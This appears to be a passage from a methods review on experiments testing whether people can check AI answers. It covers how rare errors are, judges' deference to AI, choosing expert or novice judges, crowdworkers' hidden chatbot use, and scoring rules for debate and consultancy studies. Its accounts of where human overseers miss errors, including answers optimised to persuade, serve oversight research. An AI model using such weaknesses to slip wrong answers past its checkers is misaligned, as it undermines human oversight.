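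The frequency of each type of error may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Judges who see many arithmetic slips and very few invented facts might similarly learn to look only for the slips.

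### Does the effect occur when people check AI output?

People checking AI output often rely on it more as it becomes more reliable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes this as a general finding from research on automated diagnosis, but adds that reliance rises less than the improvement in reliability would justify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed said they checked a system's work at first but stopped paying attention once it seemed to be doing a good job.

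Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs. Some of its programs were correct, some failed visibly, and some had defects that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even while feeling confident. In the earlier interviews, one person said that catching an AI citing a nonexistent article had reminded them to check more carefully, but the interviews didn't establish whether such vigilance lasts.

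None of this research compared formats at different shares of wrong AI answers, so it is unknown whether the low-prevalence effect changes the ranking of formats. The effect could also be weaker in a typical checkability experiment than in visual search, where people often make hundreds of quick decisions and have time to learn how rare the targets are. Someone who judges ten AI answers has little chance to learn the share of wrong ones. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 35% of judges will see no wrong answers (0.9¹⁰). In a short experiment, judges' prior beliefs about the share may matter more than the share they see.

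### When judges expect the system to be right

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested people who believed that a system was usually right. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how likely each of two possible answers was, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4's answers were correct on 75% of the questions. Participants updated their probabilities after reading the answer and again after about 20 minutes of online research.

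On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. If they had weighed the evidence well, research would on average have lowered their confidence in wrong answers. The research still helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones. But their final accuracy was 73% in the group that also received research suggestions from GPT-4 and 74% in the other group, compared with the 75% they could have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

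Participants' comments help explain this. Many became more confident when they found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer, although a non-expert may find no evidence for or against an answer to a difficult legal question. One participant who couldn't settle a question chose GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a reasonable rule for someone with no better information, but a judge who follows it won't catch any of the system's mistakes.

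*Confirmation bias* argues that deference also explains part of the success that Bowman and colleagues reported for people who could chat with a model. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. This fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest.

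Such a strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70%, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model on the rest, they score 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people may also have longer conversations about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on the reading comprehension questions, where participants were unlikely to know the answer already.

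Everyone in the main experiment heard the same description of GPT-4's reliability, so the results don't show how much of their trust came from that description. Some may have come from what they already believed about AI. Giving a second group the same answers but telling them nothing about reliability would help separate the two.

### Whether to tell judges the share

The simplest option is to tell judges the true share of wrong answers. This gives judges the same starting expectation whichever format they see, but it doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students learned what proportion was cancerous before each block of images and received no feedback during the main task. When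 the proportion was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

Taking the majority vote of seven students made misses slightly more common, because a majority vote amplifies any mistake that more than half of the voters make.

Telling judges an extreme share also lets them score well without checking, since judges who know that nine out of ten answers are wrong can reject everything. Even at an even split, a judge who knows that exactly five of ten answers are wrong can accept the rest unread after rejecting five. The experimenter can prevent this by drawing each answer at random and telling judges that each has a 50% chance of being wrong.

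If experimenters don't tell judges what share of the answers is wrong, judges will guess, and their guesses may depend on the format. A polished diagram could lead people to expect fewer errors than a plain list of steps would. That effect belongs in the results if the aim is to predict how a format will work in practice, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret if the aim is to find out whether the format's structure exposes mistakes.

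Judges' standards can also drift when they have no information about the share of wrong answers. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. A judge who sees very few wrong answers might similarly start rejecting answers with trivial flaws. Feedback on each decision tends to have the opposite effect, because it keeps showing people that the category is rare.

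Practice questions with feedback can also give judges a false idea of the share of wrong answers. Epping and colleagues tested a similar effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. These were mixed with images on which people received feedback, either 20% or 50% of which were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the feedback images were evenly split, although the images that needed labels had not changed. Practice questions should therefore normally have the same share of wrong answers as the main experiment.

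Experimenters can also give judges a general warning that the system makes mistakes, but its effect depends on the wording. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) asked people without medical training to search mammograms for masses while a simulated detection system marked suspicious areas. A mild warning about the system made no difference compared with a message about its benefits. In a second experiment, one group received a strong warning and was told to ignore the marks, while the other was encouraged to use them. When the marks were wrong, the warned group had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. When only 10% of images contained a mass, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. Every group received a message, so some of the difference may have come from encouraging the other group.

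The experimenter has to vary the share of wrong answers to find out whether it changes how formats rank. One group of judges could see 10% wrong answers and another 50%, with each group knowing its true share. At 10%, collecting 100 judgements of wrong answers takes 1,000 judgements in total, compared with 200 at 50%. The experimenter can get by with fewer judgements by giving everyone the same test answers and varying the share of wrong answers in earlier practice questions with feedback, as Epping and colleagues did. This tests how judges' expectations affect the results for each format, but not how judges respond to a long run of correct answers.

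Each judge should see only one share of wrong answers, because expectations can carry over from one share to another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce misses by inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

For a first comparison of formats, it is usually best to make half of the answers wrong and tell every judge so. This provides plenty of data on both error rates, and judges can't score well by giving the same verdict every time. A second group of judges can then be given a share of wrong answers closer to the one expected in practice. At the end, the experimenter can ask judges in both groups what share of the answers they thought were wrong, to check whether the formats gave them different expectations.

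## Choosing expert or novice judges

Checking an AI answer can require three kinds of expertise: knowledge of the field, skill at finding mistakes, and familiarity with the ways AI systems go wrong. Someone can have one without the others, and a job title doesn't reliably indicate any of them. For example, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a review of studies on lung scans, could not reliably compare junior with senior readers, partly because the studies defined "junior" differently.

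### Measuring each kind of expertise

A judge's expertise is often narrower than their job title suggests. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the research papers the questions were based on. They averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on questions from his own area. A study that recruits "chemists" will therefore have judges who are experts on some questions and closer to novices on others. The experimenter can test this by having candidates answer a few questions on each topic without help.

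People who know a field may still be poor at finding mistakes in it. The validators for *Tampered ML* (2026) were 83 people with graduate-level coursework in machine learning and nine expert contractors. They compared original research designs with versions containing a planted flaw, and picked the original in 123 of 210 pairs (59%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The sample deliberately included many difficult pairs, so the validators would probably do better on typical ones.

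Zhu and colleagues tested checking skill directly before admitting students to their study. For each of six mathematics problems, candidates read a model's answer and justification, decided whether the answer was correct and, if it wasn't, identified the faulty step. They passed if they were right on the one easy problem and at least four of the five harder ones. Someone guessing would pass about 9% of the time if only the verdicts counted, so a longer test would be safer. The test also used one of the main study's two formats, so it may have favoured people who are good at reading justifications. Testing candidates on answers alone would avoid this.

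Familiarity with AI errors is the hardest of the three to measure. Surveys usually ask whether people have used AI tools, but someone can use a system every day without learning when it fails. A better test is to show candidates questions without the system's answers and ask them to predict which ones it got wrong.

### Skilled players who used AI badly

A trivia tournament included a test much like this. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16. On some questions, the AI teammates could answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering, but they had to decide before hearing the question. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting.

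On other questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI teammate before giving a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while an AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

Teams of middling skill made the best use of this help, striking the best balance between accepting wrong AI answers and ignoring correct ones. One strong team ignored too many correct answers, and one weak team accepted too many wrong ones. Gor and colleagues conclude that a team's skill at answering questions does not predict its skill at using AI.

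This conclusion is based on a graph of nine teams, without a statistical test. The rules also gave lower-scoring teams the first choice of AI teammates, so teams of different skill may have worked with systems of different quality. The tournament shows that a team can be strong in one skill and weak in the other, but nine teams are too few to show that the two skills are unrelated.

Players seemed to learn how their AI teammates failed. When the two AI teammates disagreed, the team's rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. The question themes changed between games, so practice may not explain the whole increase. But if practice explains even part of it, judges new to a system could give quite different results from judges who have used it for an afternoon.

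### Ceiling and floor effects

Ceiling and floor effects can both make a useful format appear not to help. A ceiling effect occurs when judges already know whether the answer is right, so the format can't help them. A floor effect occurs when judges can't follow the supporting material at all, so even an excellent argument doesn't help them.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a study of doctors making decisions about stroke patients, shows a possible ceiling effect. With help from a language model, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, which the researchers think may be because they were already performing well.

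The hardest pairs in *Tampered ML* may have produced a floor effect. On the 79 pairs that three AI models had all got wrong, validators picked the original 40 times and the flawed version 34 times, and couldn't decide on the other five. If judges did this badly with every format, an experiment couldn't distinguish a format that would help judges who were slightly more able from one that would help nobody.

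Experimenters can detect a ceiling by measuring judges' accuracy in an answer-only condition. If judges are right 90% of the time, the questions are too easy or the judges too expert. A score near chance is not necessarily a problem. Judges in the story debates began with almost no idea which answer was right, and many reached the right verdict after reading a debate. Detecting a floor requires a separate check, such as asking judges what the supporting material claims or giving them one example with an obvious error.

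### What 19 students can establish

In their main study, Zhu and colleagues gave each of the 19 students 16 problems from a pool of 40, eight with only the answer and eight with the answer and a justification. Students had up to four minutes per problem, without paper or a calculator. Three small AI models judged all 40 problems, both with and without reasoning first.

| Judges | Accuracy with the answer alone | Accuracy with a justification |
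|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models giving an immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The students had little room to improve, while the models that answered immediately gained almost 30 points from the justifications. Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the problems, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that justifications help weak judges much more than strong ones. For the comparison with students, the researchers picked equal numbers of problems that a model had judged correctly and incorrectly when it saw only the answer and responded immediately. The 55.0% therefore mostly reflects this selection and would probably have been higher on a random set of problems.

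The models' weakness was also easy to fix without justifications. When they could write brief reasoning before deciding, they scored 85.0% on answers alone, and justifications then added only about six points. The models could have worked out most of what the justifications gave them. A human novice may not be able to do this, so these models are a doubtful substitute for one.

The students gave 306 answers in total. Excluding one attention check per student leaves roughly 144 judgements per condition. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of justifications would run from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about six. The study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely for students like these, but it can't establish that justifications harmed them.

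It also can't show whether the weaker students benefited more. With eight answers per condition, one extra mistake changes a student's score by 12.5 points. Every student had also passed the placement test, so the group contained few weak judges.

### Reporting who a format helps

To learn whether a format helps novices more than experts, an experimenter needs to measure the interaction between format and ability, which is the difference between the two groups' benefits. Suppose quotations raise novices' accuracy from 60% to 75% and experts' from 90% to 95%. Novices gain 15 percentage points and experts gain 5, so the interaction is 10 points.

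However, the experts could have gained at most 10 points. Researchers can also compare the groups by their odds of a right verdict, the number of right verdicts divided by the number of wrong ones. Quotations double the novices' odds, from 1.5 to 3, and slightly more than double the experts', from 9 to 19. By this measure, the two groups benefit about equally. Publishing each group's accuracy in every format lets readers make both comparisons.

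A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists either no AI help or GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning led to significantly better diagnoses than the list for both general radiologists (p = 0.011) and specialists (p = 0.003).

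These tests show an advantage in both groups, but not whether it was larger in one. The groups also overlapped, because radiologists could name more than one specialism, and the specialists' results covered only cases in their own area. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning, compared with 65% for the first diagnosis in its list, so the outputs differed in accuracy as well as format.

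With equal numbers of experts and novices, estimating the interaction between expertise and format as precisely as the format's overall effect takes about four times as many judgements. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) found no significant interaction between doctors' seniority and AI help (p = 0.10). The researchers warn that, with only 42 doctors, this is not evidence that everyone benefited equally.

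The experimenter must also measure ability and benefit on different questions. A judge who has bad luck on the answer-only questions will probably have more ordinary luck with the new format, and so will seem to have benefited from it. Across many judges, those with the lowest initial scores will appear to gain most, even if the format does nothing.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found this illusion when they analysed the work of 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. When the researchers used the same cases to measure skill and benefit, radiologists who made larger errors on their own seemed to benefit significantly more from AI (p < 0.001). When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer significant.

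### Certifying a gap with GPQA

Researchers can check in advance that a set of questions separates experts from non-experts. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how they validated it. Experts wrote the questions, and other people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field tried to answer them. Highly skilled non-experts also tried, with free use of the web, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

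The experts were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts scored 34%, and guessing would have given 25%. Because the non-experts could look things up, the gap can't come only from missing facts that are easy to find. GPQA therefore complements the story experiments, in which a judge could have settled most questions by reading the hidden text.

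A smaller set called GPQA Diamond contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts, since some experts will have guessed correctly and some non-experts will have been unlucky. An experimenter who uses these questions should test them again on people like the intended judges. The new test should also ask people to judge proposed answers. Rein and colleagues measured whether people could answer the questions, and someone who can't find an answer may still be able to check one.

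Models have since overtaken the experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the best model scored 39% when GPQA was new and that models passed the expert range within roughly a year. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026. The company no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have stopped distinguishing between them.

This makes the questions more useful for some checkability experiments, because PhD-level experts can now serve as the weaker judges, with the answer key replacing someone more capable. But a model that scores 95.45% gets only nine of the 198 Diamond questions wrong. To get enough wrong answers, the experimenter would have to plant errors, optimise wrong answers or use an older model.

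### Professionals given wrong advice

Several medical studies have compared how people with different amounts of experience respond to wrong AI advice:

- Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.
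- Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case had one version with a good AI estimate of the cancer risk and another with a bad one, and each trainee saw only one version.
- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI findings. Some of these findings were false alarms.

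| Study and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: accuracy with correct advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct treatment decisions with good estimates, then with bad ones | 77.3%, then 45.3% | 90.7%, then 89.3% |
| Brain scans: scans rated normal without AI, then with a false alarm | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

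In all three studies, wrong advice harmed the least experienced group most. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar pattern in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

The studies disagree about how much experience protects judges from wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong, while the advanced trainees hardly changed their decisions. The trainees read descriptions of findings that someone else had picked out, which may have made bad estimates easier to reject. All the advanced trainees had also completed a placement in breast imaging, so their resistance may have come more from knowledge of that field than from years of work. Each of the three studies had fewer than 30 participants.

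The much larger study by Yu and colleagues seems to contradict them. It found that years of experience, specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist benefited from AI. But the researchers measured the average benefit, and most of the AI's predictions were good. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI was off by less than 20 in 176,130 assessments and by more than 80 in only 371. Experienced radiologists could therefore have been much better at resisting the worst predictions without noticeably changing the average.

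In the mammogram study, the least and most experienced groups were less than three points apart when the advice was correct, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. Averaging the two cases can easily hide the larger gap, so a study of formats should compare novices and experts separately on correct and wrong answers.

### When novices can stand in for future experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers often recruit novices to stand in for experts who will one day check systems more capable than they are. This comparison has some support. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) predicts that future problems will be too technical, or involve too many fields, for any one person to check fully. For example, a heart specialist reviewing a treatment plan that also depends on cancer genetics is a novice for part of the job.

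Novices are a fair stand-in for the future experts when both groups lack the same kind of thing and can use the same kind of help. If both are missing facts, and the format supplies those facts in quotations that either could understand, a result with novices may well carry over. The comparison is weaker when reading the format requires training. A formal derivation could be useless to a novice and very useful to a mathematician who can check each line but could never have found the proof. An experiment with novices would then show a floor effect, leading researchers to reject a format that works for the people who need it.

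Experts also have their own opinions. The medical studies suggest that novices follow wrong advice more readily, and the strong trivia team that ignored correct answers suggests that skilled people may trust themselves too much. Experiments with novices may therefore overstate how often experts would accept wrong answers and understate how often they would reject correct ones. A format that mainly makes people more cautious could test well with novices but make experts' judgments worse.

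Experimenters can already test whether novices are an adequate stand-in for experts. They could give novices moderately hard questions and experts much harder ones, choosing both sets so that each group is right about 60% of the time when it sees only the answer. Giving experts a short deadline would not replace the harder questions, because they would still understand whatever they had time to read. If the formats rank in the same order for both groups, the case for using novices in later experiments is stronger. Judges should also mark the step or claim that led them to reject an answer, because the two groups could be equally accurate while catching different errors.

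## Recruiting, training and paying judges, and giving them feedback

Crowdworkers are the quickest judges to recruit, but the experimenter can't watch them work and usually knows little about them. Freelancers take longer to hire but are more likely to stay. Parrish and colleagues switched from crowdworkers to freelancers for their second debate experiment so that judges would complete whole batches of tasks. Students and in-house staff are easier to train and supervise, but there are fewer of them.

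| Experiment | Judges | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 freelancers, chosen from 32 | Bonus of up to 60 cents per judgement |
| Wen and colleagues, question answering | 35 freelancers, chosen from 45 | $3 for a correct verdict, $1.50 for a wrong one |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students, chosen from 20 | $1 to $9 per verdict |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 workers from a referral-based platform, chosen from 30 | $35 an hour |
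| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, most of them students | Hourly, whatever their score |

Crowdworkers are also the cheapest. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid them $15 an hour to answer surveys. The freelancers in the question-answering experiment used the full three minutes on each question, so they earned $30 to $60 an hour, depending on how often they were right. Khan and colleagues' judges worked for over a thousand hours, which at $35 an hour comes to more than $35,000.

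Well-paid judges with relevant skills can still be inattentive. Wen and colleagues recruited students with Python experience but dropped half of them after a training phase. Some had submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's work. Others had tested programs with input in the wrong format and then marked the programs as wrong.

In-house judges are usually more careful, but they may know what the experimenters hope to find. Six of the 19 judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment belonged to the research team. A judge can always tell a debate from a consultancy, so a researcher who expects debate to work better might unintentionally try harder in debates. Outside judges who don't know the hypothesis avoid this risk.

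### How screening changes the result

Screening judges improves the data, but the results then apply only to people who would pass the same screen. Parrish and colleagues chose people for their pilot partly based on two short writing samples, and their final 16 judges were 11% of the 144 who applied.

Screening can also change the measured difference between formats. Wen and colleagues removed ten freelancers for low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. If all ten would have accepted every answer, their false acceptance rate would have been 100% both before and after the model's training. Including them with the 35 who remained would then have reduced the measured increase from 24 points to 24 × 35/45, or about 19. The 24-point increase describes people who at least try to check, so the 19-point figure would be a better guide to a workplace where some people don't.

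Khan and colleagues screened judges on their agreement with other judges and their written explanations, not against the answer key, because they wanted a procedure that would work even when nobody knows the answers. When they later checked accuracy, the most accurate judges were largely those who had agreed most with the others. This pattern may not hold for answers optimised to persuade. If most judges are fooled, the few who aren't will have low agreement scores, and the screen will remove them.

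### When excluding judges biases a comparison

Excluding judges after the experiment is riskier than screening them beforehand, because the format may have caused the behaviour that gets them excluded. Suppose different people judge each format. With quotations, 5% of judges perform at chance (50%) and the rest are right 85% of the time. With debates, 20% find the transcripts so confusing that they perform at chance, and the rest are also right 85% of the time. The averages across all judges are about 83% for quotations and 78% for debates. If the experimenter removes everyone who performed at chance, both formats average 85% and the difference disappears.

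Removing the fastest judges causes a similar problem if one format is quicker to check. The bias is smaller when every judge sees every format, since excluding a judge then removes data from every format. Even so, the experimenter should choose the exclusion rule before looking at the results and base it on something the format can't affect, such as a comprehension question that everyone answers before the first item. Publishing the results with and without the exclusions also helps.

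### Judges who secretly use AI

A judge who pastes the question into a chatbot is no longer weaker than the system being checked. The best direct evidence on how often this happens is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. These people used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

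The rate in a checkability experiment could easily be higher. Participants used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and tasks that involve judging AI answers tend to be both. The histories also leave out other chatbots, which 76.5% of the participants used more than once a month. But all of them used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may have relied on it more than other Prolific workers do.

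The 5% of workers who used AI most accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. An experiment with 20 judges from this pool would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of these heavy users, each of whom might supply a twentieth of the data.

The choice of platform makes a large difference. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI, compared with 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

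Some participants may not be people at all. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes people who use a model for part of a task from AI agents that complete whole studies with little or no human oversight. Estimates of how common such agents are vary widely:

- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human, but flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, as Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool.
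- In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI agents, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. Inattentive people online may fail more often than that, so the higher figures could include some careless humans.

### Why detection is hard when judges only click

Most methods for detecting AI use analyze writing, so they don't work on accept or reject verdicts. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written responses. They most often relied on an AI-like writing style to identify them. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions, but Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers.

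Asking people whether they used AI is not reliable either. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68% of the people whose histories they examined had used AI on a study at least once. When they surveyed a separate group of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever done so, and an indirect method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. Stanford's business school describes another survey in which about a third of Prolific users admitted to using AI for open-ended questions.

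Xu and Malkin had more success with records of copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, and the method would miss a judge who photographs the screen and then clicks a verdict. Asking judges to explain each verdict in a sentence takes time, but the records could then show whether they pasted in their explanations.

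Counting how often people left the survey page was much less effective. It classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but only 46 of the 199 were suspected AI users, so a rule that never flagged anyone would have been right 77% of the time. Removing people who finish quickly wouldn't help, since the suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference was not statistically significant.

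Trying to prevent AI use can create other problems. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. On a better platform, politely asking participants not to use AI may be enough. On Prolific, suspected use fell from four of 50 people to none of 50 when the survey included this request, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

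### What AI use does to a comparison of formats

If judges use AI equally often in every format, and the AI's verdict doesn't depend on the format, the differences between formats shrink. When AI makes 10% of the judgements, for example, a true difference of ten points would appear as nine. Sehgal and colleagues report a simulation in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* in which AI help on 10% of submissions reduced an effect by the same proportion, from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

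Unequal use is more dangerous because it can create a difference between formats where none exists. Plain text is easier to paste into a chatbot than an interactive graph. Suppose judges on their own are right 70% of the time with either format, but 20% of the verdicts on plain text come from an AI that is right 98% of the time. Plain text will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 98%, or 75.6%, and seem easier to check than the graph.

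The safest alternative is to have people judge in a supervised room, on computers without access to chatbots. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students before their online surveys, and saw none of them browse other websites, which was common online. Having judges share their screens on a video call offers some of the same protection. If supervising everyone would cost too much, the experimenter can supervise a small group and compare its accuracy with that of the online judges in the answer-only condition. If the online judges are much more accurate, some of them are probably getting help.

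### Paying judges to report their true confidence

Confidence reports can show whether a format helps judges recognise when they might be wrong, but only if judges have a reason to report honestly. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which judges maximise their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report would lower their expected payment.

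Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic rule:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

p is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The first term penalizes being confidently wrong far more than being unsure. It is 0 for complete confidence in the correct answer, −1 for even odds, and about −4.3 for a judge who gave the correct answer only a 5% chance.

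To see why honesty pays, suppose a judge believes that answer A has probability q of being correct and reports r. The expected value of the first term is

q log₂(r) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r).

This is highest where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is true only when r = q.

The second term makes the judge weigh the benefit of another round against the penalty for it. A judge who stops at even odds scores −1. If another round would leave them 63% sure of one answer or the other, their expected score before the penalty would rise to about −0.95, a gain just large enough to offset the penalty.

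These scores also reveal overconfidence that accuracy doesn't measure. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies with human advocates, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had reported even odds at the start and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of that loss, so much of the rest must come from judges who were confident and wrong. The average score in human debates was −0.89.

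The score affected judges' place on a leaderboard but not their pay, and judges often stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round. Michael and colleagues suggest that their penalty did not account for the effort of judging another round.

Judges must also understand the scoring rule, even if it is proper. Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score during training, which is also proper, but many thought they should always report maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for accurate probabilities, and had them spend an hour or two on a calibration game, in which people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right.

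### A payment rule that rewards overconfidence

Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges based on both their verdict and their confidence in it. The last two columns show what a judge expects to earn if they think their verdict has a 50% or 75% chance of being right.

| Reported confidence | Paid if right | Paid if wrong | Expected at 50% | Expected at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5 | $7 |
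| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |

Reporting full confidence always pays best, even for a judge who is guessing at random. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payment rule is not a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage judges from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the reported confidence as true probabilities. Judges didn't always report full confidence, though. After the model's training, they often accepted wrong programs at 75% confidence.

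The payments still give judges a reason to pick the verdict they think more likely, but they may also raise the false acceptance rate by pushing judges to guess when they are unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. If judges are unsure about 20% of wrong programs and guess instead of saying so, they will accept about half of those programs, which adds about ten percentage points to the false acceptance rate.

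A quadratic rule with the same top and bottom payments would pay 9 − 8(1 − p)² dollars, where p is the probability the judge gives to the true verdict. A judge who thinks both verdicts equally likely would expect $5 for reporting full confidence, $6.50 for 75% and $7 for "unsure". A judge who is 75% sure would expect $7, $7.50 and $7 for the same reports, so the honest report earns the most in both cases. However, someone who clicks "unsure" every time without reading anything also earns $7 per program. Checking adds at most $2 to that, which may be too little for ten minutes' work. The experimenter can lower all the payments by the same amount and scale up the differences between them, and the rule will still be proper.

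### Matching penalties to the intended use

Paying the same for every correct verdict encourages judges to accept any answer they think is more likely right than wrong. That suits an application in which both kinds of error are equally costly. Suppose instead that accepting a correct answer saves $1 of work, accepting a wrong one costs $9 to put right, and rejecting an answer costs nothing. If a is the saving and L the loss, the judge should accept only when the probability that the answer is correct is above

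L / (a + L) = 9 / (1 + 9) = 90%.

An experiment can pay judges 10 cents for each correct answer they accept and deduct 90 cents for each wrong one they accept. Judges need a starting balance large enough to cover their mistakes, because the penalty can't deter them once the balance reaches zero.

Parrish and colleagues initially set bonuses that made it worthwhile for judges to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. Partway through the experiment, the researchers raised this threshold to 75%.

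| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without arguments, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Without arguments, 75% threshold | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| With arguments, 60% threshold | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| With arguments, 75% threshold | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

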